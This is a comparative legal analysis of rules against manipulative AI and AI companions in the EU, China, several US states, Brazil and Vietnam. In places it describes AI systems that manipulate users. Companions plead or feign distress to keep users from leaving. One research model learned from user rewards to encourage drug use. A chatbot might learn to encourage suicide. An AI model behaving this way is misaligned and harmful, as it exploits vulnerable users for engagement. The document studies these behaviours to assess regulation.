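The Commission considered switching these features off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because of concerns about business models and the consumer experience. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen called the decision proportionate and said that many consumers want such features. Several members of the European Parliament objected. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak calls the decision a "historic mistake", and the Belgian Social Democrat Kathleen Van Brempt argues that it puts all the responsibility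 on users (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, also thinks the Commission is too lenient on addictive design and personalised advertising.

Virkkunen's argument supports leaving features such as autoplay off by default but letting people turn them on. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in, although people who answer such consultations are unlikely to be typical consumers.

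The critics have the better case about features that weaken self-control, because the people who most need to turn them off may be the least likely to do so. Turning a feature off later may also work less well than never having it on. In the 2023 experiment on X, turning off the algorithm did not measurably reverse its effect on people's political views. That experiment did not test compulsive use, however, and a trial comparing on and off as the default setting would be better evidence.

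Requiring users to opt in could become a nuisance if apps kept asking them to turn the features on. Domínguez de Olazábal fears the off switch could become one too, and compares it to cookie banners, which companies made so annoying that people blamed the privacy rules. The proposal would partly guard against this by banning repeated requests to reconsider a choice. Article 29 would also prohibit any design that undermines the new digital rules, such as an off switch that few users could find.

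Domínguez de Olazábal is also concerned that companies might use the switch as a defence for manipulation. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that a feature can breach Article 10 even if users can disable it.

### Vulnerable consumers and AI agents

The current directive recognises vulnerability due to infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal would add any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The proposed wording is broader than Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act because it could include a grieving widower or a lonely man of 45. It might not cover someone who is merely tired, although Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion and loneliness can also change how people respond to pressure.

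*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that companies might have to monitor users to find out who is vulnerable, which would conflict with the GDPR. The proposed Act's articles on personalised advertising and pricing partly answer this, because they do not require traders to collect more data to identify minors or vulnerable people. CCIA's request for clearer wording elsewhere in the proposal is more convincing. It also points out that the ban on repeated prompts could cover useful reminders, such as a request to turn on stronger login protection. An exception for genuine security warnings would solve that problem.

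The proposal's rules on advertising are narrower than the Commission's earlier plans. The proposal would ban advertisements that use profiling to target minors or that rely on sensitive data. The impact assessment had also favoured a ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities more generally, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal omits it. If a lender targeted people who had just lost their jobs, an authority would still have to use the general rules on unfair practices or Article 5(1)(b).

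The proposal also has rules on AI agents, programs that act for consumers, for example by comparing prices and placing orders. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well here. One difficulty is that a shop might mislead the agent without the consumer seeing its website. Rules based on whether an interface is likely to deceive a consumer are hard to apply in this case, even though the consumer bears the loss.

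In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU, so it consists largely of the small, widespread losses that Article 5 does not cover.

CCIA calls this overlap an "enforcement maze", because data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities could all investigate the same chatbot and reach inconsistent decisions. But merging the rules would be difficult, since each authority looks for something different, and it would not be worthwhile if companion apps then escaped scrutiny altogether. It would be better for the authorities to agree in advance which of them leads and to share the evidence.

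### Children and the proposed KIDS Act

The Commission proposed a separate law for minors, the EU KIDS Act, in September 2026. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. The Belgian MEP Liesbet Sommen says the KIDS Act would make safer social media the norm for children, and asks why adults should not have the same protection.

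The proposed Digital Fairness Act leaves age checks to the KIDS Act, but it would ban selling minors loot boxes, which are paid packages with unknown contents in video games. It would also switch off virtual currencies for minors unless a parent approved. Loot boxes use the same unpredictable rewards that keep people scrolling. To enforce the ban, an authority would only have to show that a game sold loot boxes to children, whereas under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act it would have to show that an AI system exploited a child's age and that significant harm was likely.

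### What an authority has to prove

The table compares the main rules. The last two rows describe a proposal that lawmakers may still change.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What an authority has to prove | Significant harm needed? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that materially distorts decisions | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
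| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Exploitation of age, disability or a social or economic situation that materially distorts behaviour | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses dealing with consumers | An unfair practice likely to affect a consumer's decision, or a blacklisted practice | No | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in coordinated cross-border cases |
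| GDPR | Organisations that use personal data | Use of the data without a legal basis, or in an unfair or hidden way | No | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | An interface that deceives or manipulates users or impairs their free choice | No | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA, systemic risk | Very large platforms and search engines | Failure to assess a systemic risk properly or take reasonable steps to reduce it | No, but the risk must be systemic | 6% of worldwide turnover |
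| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Businesses dealing with consumers online | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or a blacklisted dark pattern | No | 6% of worldwide turnover in Commission cases |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Businesses dealing with consumers online | A feature likely to encourage compulsive use that users cannot switch off | No | 6% of worldwide turnover in Commission cases |

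## Prohibitions and restrictions outside the EU

Few countries have a general ban on manipulative AI like the one in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Most other laws apply only to particular kinds of product, user or harm, so authorities often have less to prove. For example, Chinese rules forbid AI companions from holding on to users who ask to leave, whatever their age. From 1 January 2027, companies in Washington State will have to take reasonable measures to prevent AI companions from pleading with users to stay, but only when the users are minors. Texas's AI law covers such pleas only if someone intended them to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

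### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's rules on recommender systems took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8, as translated in Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), prohibits algorithmic models that violate the law or ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". An authority does not have to identify a banned technique, an impaired decision or significant harm. But the rules do not define addiction or excessive consumption, so the authority has wide discretion. The article probably would not cover the shopping feed that costs each user €4 a year either.

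Companies must also let users turn off recommendations, or at least let them stop the system from using their personal characteristics. Users can delete the tags a company has attached to them. Other articles prohibit companies from leading minors into online addiction and from charging people unreasonably different prices because of their shopping habits.

Article 14 deals with attention steering more directly than anything in the EU ban. It forbids companies to use algorithms to block information, recommend things excessively, or manipulate search results and lists of trending topics. But Article 11 requires them to promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in trending lists. The rules therefore restrict how companies steer attention, but also require them to steer it towards content the state approves of. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence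 could object to both kinds of steering.

If a company refuses to correct a breach of Article 8 or 14, or the breach is serious, the authorities can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, unless another law sets a different penalty.

### China's rules on AI companions

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on "human-like" AI (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). The draft covered any service that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this definition could cover only AI companions or almost every chatbot.

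Five Chinese government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply only when the emotional interaction is sustained. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude services such as customer support, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction. General assistants remain a difficult case, because some people use them for comfort every night. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for unclear definitions.

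Article 8 contains the two provisions closest to the EU ban. One forbids providers from indulging users excessively, making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and damaging their real relationships. The other forbids using emotional manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the second provision could cover improper sales tactics and investment advice.

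Neither Chinese provision requires significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act concerns whether someone's ability to decide was impaired, while the Chinese rule on decisions concerns whether the decision was unreasonable, which gives officials more room to substitute their own view of how people should spend their money. The provision on dependence has a different weakness, because its wording joins excessive indulgence, dependence and damaged relationships, and an authority may therefore have to prove all three. A company could then argue, as it could in the EU, that its heaviest users were isolated before they installed the app.

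Article 10 of China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI interactive services bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction (full text in City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). An authority could look for such a goal in design documents or in what the company trained the model to maximise. A company that rewarded its model for longer conversations would presumably argue that its goal was engagement rather than addiction.

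Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, and the service may not obstruct the exit by carrying on the conversation. The chat log would be enough to prove a breach. The article also covers cases where the companion hints that it has "one more thing" to say, without expressing distress or making a threat. This tactic kept people longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

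The rules are stricter for minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. For older people, providers must give guidance and prominent warnings. 董 and 汪 object that the rules use a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose also considering people's mental condition. A depressed 45-year-old man, for example, benefits from the general provisions but not from these extra protections.

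All users must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and those who show signs of dependence must get a prominent notice that they are talking to AI. Duan and colleagues expect people who know they are talking to AI to be much less likely to become dependent. That seems optimistic, since most people who install a companion app already know this.

Providers must also intervene when a user is clearly in danger or suffering a major financial loss, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but providers can only do it by analysing intimate conversations. The rules require them to protect privacy in the process, but do not specify how.

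The fines are small, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches or a refusal to correct them, and reaching 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when the breach harms someone's life or health. More seriously for providers, the authorities can order them to stop the service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it. Providers need this assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to cover providers based abroad.

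### Intent in Texas

Texas's AI law has applied since 1 January 2026. Section 552.052 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, headed "Manipulation of human behavior", prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime.

A company that deliberately released a chatbot that urged people to kill themselves would break the law even if every user ignored the chatbot. In the EU, by contrast, an authority would have to show that the chatbot was at least reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

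A ban that requires intent may not cover manipulation that no one planned. The model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage simulated users to take drugs because some of those users rewarded it for doing so. If a commercial chatbot learned the same behaviour, its developer could truthfully deny having intended it. The state might argue that a company that discovers the behaviour and keeps the chatbot running has come to intend it, but knowing about the behaviour is not the same as intending it.

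The section does not cover milder kinds of manipulation. The bill as introduced, available on the Texas Legislature's website, had a second ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices, under a heading about circumventing informed decision-making. That was the closest Texas came to a ban like Article 5(1)(a), but the enacted law does not include it. The omission matters less because Texas consumer law already prohibits deceptive trade practices.

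Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. A company that fails to do so faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a correctable violation or $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncorrectable one, and more for each day that a violation continues. The law presumes that companies took reasonable care. It also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing. This gives companies a reason to test, although the wording of this protection does not expressly require them to fix what they find.

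An older California law also depends on intent. Since 2019 it has banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. It covers some political manipulation even if no harm results. But disclosing the bot is a complete defence, so a chatbot that says it is artificial could still lie about the election date without breaching this law.

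### The first companion laws in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. It requires clear and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human, and referrals to crisis services when the system identifies a risk of self-harm, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was one of several child-safety bills announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025). Companies need a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), they must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for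 their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These laws address the dangers of mistaking a machine for a person and of getting no help in a crisis, but they do much less about emotional pressure. California's reminders to known minors come every three hours, so a teenager who spends an hour with a companion every night would never see one. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that SB 243, unlike the newer laws in those two states, has no strong prohibition on manipulative engagement techniques.

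Californian lawmakers tried to go further in 2025 with the bill AB 1064. In its tracker *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, the American consumer group Public Citizen classes AB 1064 as protecting minors from manipulative features, and SB 243 as protecting them only from extreme harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, saying its restrictions were so broad that they could end up keeping minors off chatbots altogether.

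### Bans on particular tactics

By June 2026, eleven US states had chatbot laws, and Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) report that these laws typically require disclosure and crisis procedures for all users and add protections for minors, including bans on some manipulative tactics. California's SB 243 does not fit this pattern. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any public service that mainly simulates human conversation, while others cover only chatbots that can sustain a relationship.

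Washington has one of the most detailed lists of tactics. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to keep a companion chatbot from using techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The Act names eight:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- praising the user excessively to foster attachment or prolong use
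- imitating a romantic partner
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

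The fourth item describes the companion's plea almost exactly. An authority would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures, but not that a teenager stayed longer, made a worse decision or suffered any harm. Chat logs full of pleas would be good evidence of that failure, while a single isolated plea would not be.

Some items are harder to apply because they cover praise or statements "designed" to have a certain effect. If a model learned flattery from users' ratings, the operator could say that nobody designed it. The items on romance and feigned distress do not contain that word, so they apply more easily to behaviour that emerges from training.

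A fixed list also leaves gaps. Hinting that there is "one more thing" to say, for example, neither feigns distress nor openly discourages a break. The eight items are only examples, so an authority could still argue that the hint prolongs an emotional relationship. China's rule against obstructing the exit covers the hint more clearly.

The restrictions on these eight tactics apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. This gives operators a reason not to find out their users' ages. Adults get a notice at the start and every three hours saying that the chatbot is not human, but no protection from the tactics.

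Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* points out that individuals can sue to enforce the Washington law, which they cannot do under Texas's AI law. But they would sue under Washington's consumer protection act, which allows private claims only for injury to business or property. A teenager whose companion chatbot talked him into buying gifts would have a better claim than one who became isolated and depressed. The limit on private claims does not apply to the state's attorney general.

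### Adam's Law in California

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), companies must take measures to prevent companion chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, children will be limited to one hour of chatbot use at a time and two hours a day. Parents can change these limits or block access for children under 16.

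Companies will also have to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. Auditors can look for forms of pressure that lawmakers did not think of, which partly makes up for a weakness of tactic lists. According to Orrick, the law takes effect on 1 July 2027, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a court counted each affected child as a separate violation, a company that intentionally broke the rules with 1,000 children could owe $15 million. Children who suffer actual harm can sue under parts of the law.

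Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Operators therefore no longer benefit from not knowing a user's age. Adults have to either go through an age check or use a product made for children. A company that gave everyone the protections for minors would also protect its lonely adult users, although many of them might resent the time limits.

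The other bills that Newsom signed that day are blunter. One stops platforms from giving under-16s addictive feeds and autoplay, even with a parent's consent. Another, SB 867, bans toys that contain companion chatbots from 2027 until 2031. California authorities will only have to show that a toy contains such a chatbot, whereas under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act an authority would have to show that the toy exploited children's age and was likely to cause serious harm. The California ban therefore also covers harmless toys and useful ones, such as a talking bear that helps a child practise reading.

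In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the Chinese researcher 辛 (2026) compared China's draft with the earlier New York and California laws. According to 辛, the American laws leave adults to choose their relationships with AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their social relationships. The comparison remains largely accurate for adults, but the laws of 2026 have brought several American states much closer to China in how they treat minors.

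### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal ban specifically on manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies on a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

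The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The €20 million that customers lost through the shopping feed would therefore count as substantial even if none of them lost more than €4, and the false stock warnings would be deceptive whatever the size of the loss. The companion's pleas are a harder case because the company would say that users can avoid any injury by closing the app, and the FTC would need evidence that some users could not reasonably be expected to do so.

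In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. In the same month Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The settlement shows that laws not specific to AI can lead to large payments for manipulative design, at least when customers lose money.

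### Free-speech objections

When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, the company argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government interference, covered its chatbot's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case, a federal court in Florida refused to accept that a language model's output is automatically protected speech. It also allowed product liability claims that concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, as 段 and colleagues report. The ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties later settled.

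The objection to lists of banned tactics is more serious. Washington's Act allows a companion to say "goodnight" to a 15-year-old but not "I'll be lonely without you". A rule that depends on what a speaker says normally has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because studies had found only a correlation with aggression and small effects. A chatbot company could make a similar argument about current research on companions and well-being.

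The states can reasonably respond that American law gives misleading commercial speech no constitutional protection. A companion chatbot's message that it is lonely is false, and the company sends it to keep a customer. This argument works well for feigned distress at the end of a conversation and for requests to buy gifts. It works less well for romance, since love stories are ordinary fiction and a teenager may ask the chatbot to write one. A court might therefore strike down part of Washington's list and leave the rest in force, which the Act allows.

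Rules about design, such as a two-hour limit, are easier to defend because they apply whatever the chatbot says. The position of feeds is less clear, because choosing what to publish can itself be expression. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about content as protected expression, but left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of an earlier Californian law on addictive feeds stand, but blocked a rule on showing children the number of likes.

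Adam's Law raises a further difficulty, because age checks burden adults who want to speak anonymously. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites, but that ruling concerned material that states may keep from minors, and states have no general power to keep conversation from minors.

Texas tried to prevent conflict with the right of free speech by providing that its AI law may not be interpreted in a way that adversely affects that right. This makes the law safer from challenge but also gives defendants another argument. In China, the article that bans emotional manipulation also imposes political censorship by banning content contrary to "socialist core values", and companies have no comparable constitutional defence.

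### Brazil and Vietnam

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve it before it can become law. The Senate's text would prohibit AI systems whose purpose is to instigate or induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or other fundamental rights.

The harm does not have to be significant, and fundamental rights could include the right to vote freely, so the ban might cover political manipulation that is hard to bring under Article 5. But the word "purpose" raises a problem similar to the one "purposefully" raises in the EU. It could mean what the developer intended, in which case the ban would not cover an AI companion that learned on its own to plead with users. It could also mean what the system is directed at, which an authority could infer from the training objective.

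The bill also covers systems meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities. It does not limit vulnerabilities to age, disability and social or economic situation, so loneliness and grief could count.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, prohibits using fake or simulated people or events to deceive or manipulate people intentionally and systematically, if this seriously harms their lawful rights and interests. The ban would fit a case in which a gang clones relatives' voices to steal savings. It would be of little use against an AI companion that openly presents itself as artificial and may not be part of anyone's deliberate plan to manipulate people. A separate provision prohibits exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, such as children and older people, in ways that cause harm.

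### What each legal trigger catches and misses

The table applies several of these rules to four invented cases. "Not covered" means only that the rule in that row does not apply, but general consumer law or a claim for damages still may.

| Rule | A companion pleads with an adult who says goodbye | It does the same to a 14-year-old | A shop shows false stock warnings | A chatbot learns by itself to encourage suicide |
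|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 and 2026 rules | Covered | Covered | Only if it leads to excessive consumption | Covered |
| Texas AI law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered without intent |
| New York companion law | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Not covered | Referral to crisis services |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Disclosure only | Covered if the operator knows the user's age or the chatbot is directed to minors | Not covered | Reasonable preventive measures required |
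| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Only if the company treats everyone as a minor | Probably covered | Not covered | Crisis procedure required |
| FTC's general powers | Only with substantial injury | Only with substantial injury | Covered | Possibly covered |

A ban based on intent is the best way to punish people who set out to do harm, because it applies even when they fail. It also spares developers whose products go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. But it works poorly for systems that learn from users' reactions, and a company can strengthen its defence by never checking what its model has learned.

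A rule based on effects covers those systems whatever tactic they use, but gathering evidence takes time, and people go on using the product meanwhile. The harm a rule requires matters as much as what triggers it. The FTC can add up small losses, while regulators enforcing the EU ban generally cannot.

Rules about design features are the easiest to enforce, since a screenshot or chat log may be enough to prove a violation, and they can apply before anyone gets hurt. But they can go out of date quickly. If a law bans pleading with users to stay, a system trained to maximize session length may learn to use hints or cliffhangers instead. China's exit rule is more durable than a list of banned emotional tactics because it entitles users to end the conversation when they ask, whatever tactic the system uses.

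Strict measures are easier to justify when they cover only certain users, and few people object to keeping romantic AI companions away from children. But users lose Washington's protection from the eight tactics when they turn 18, though they are no less attached to their companions than the day before, and lonely older adults never had that protection. For adults, a right to leave without the companion arguing would be a modest first step. It requires no age check, diagnosis or proof of intent, and it restricts very little that a company could have a good reason to say.
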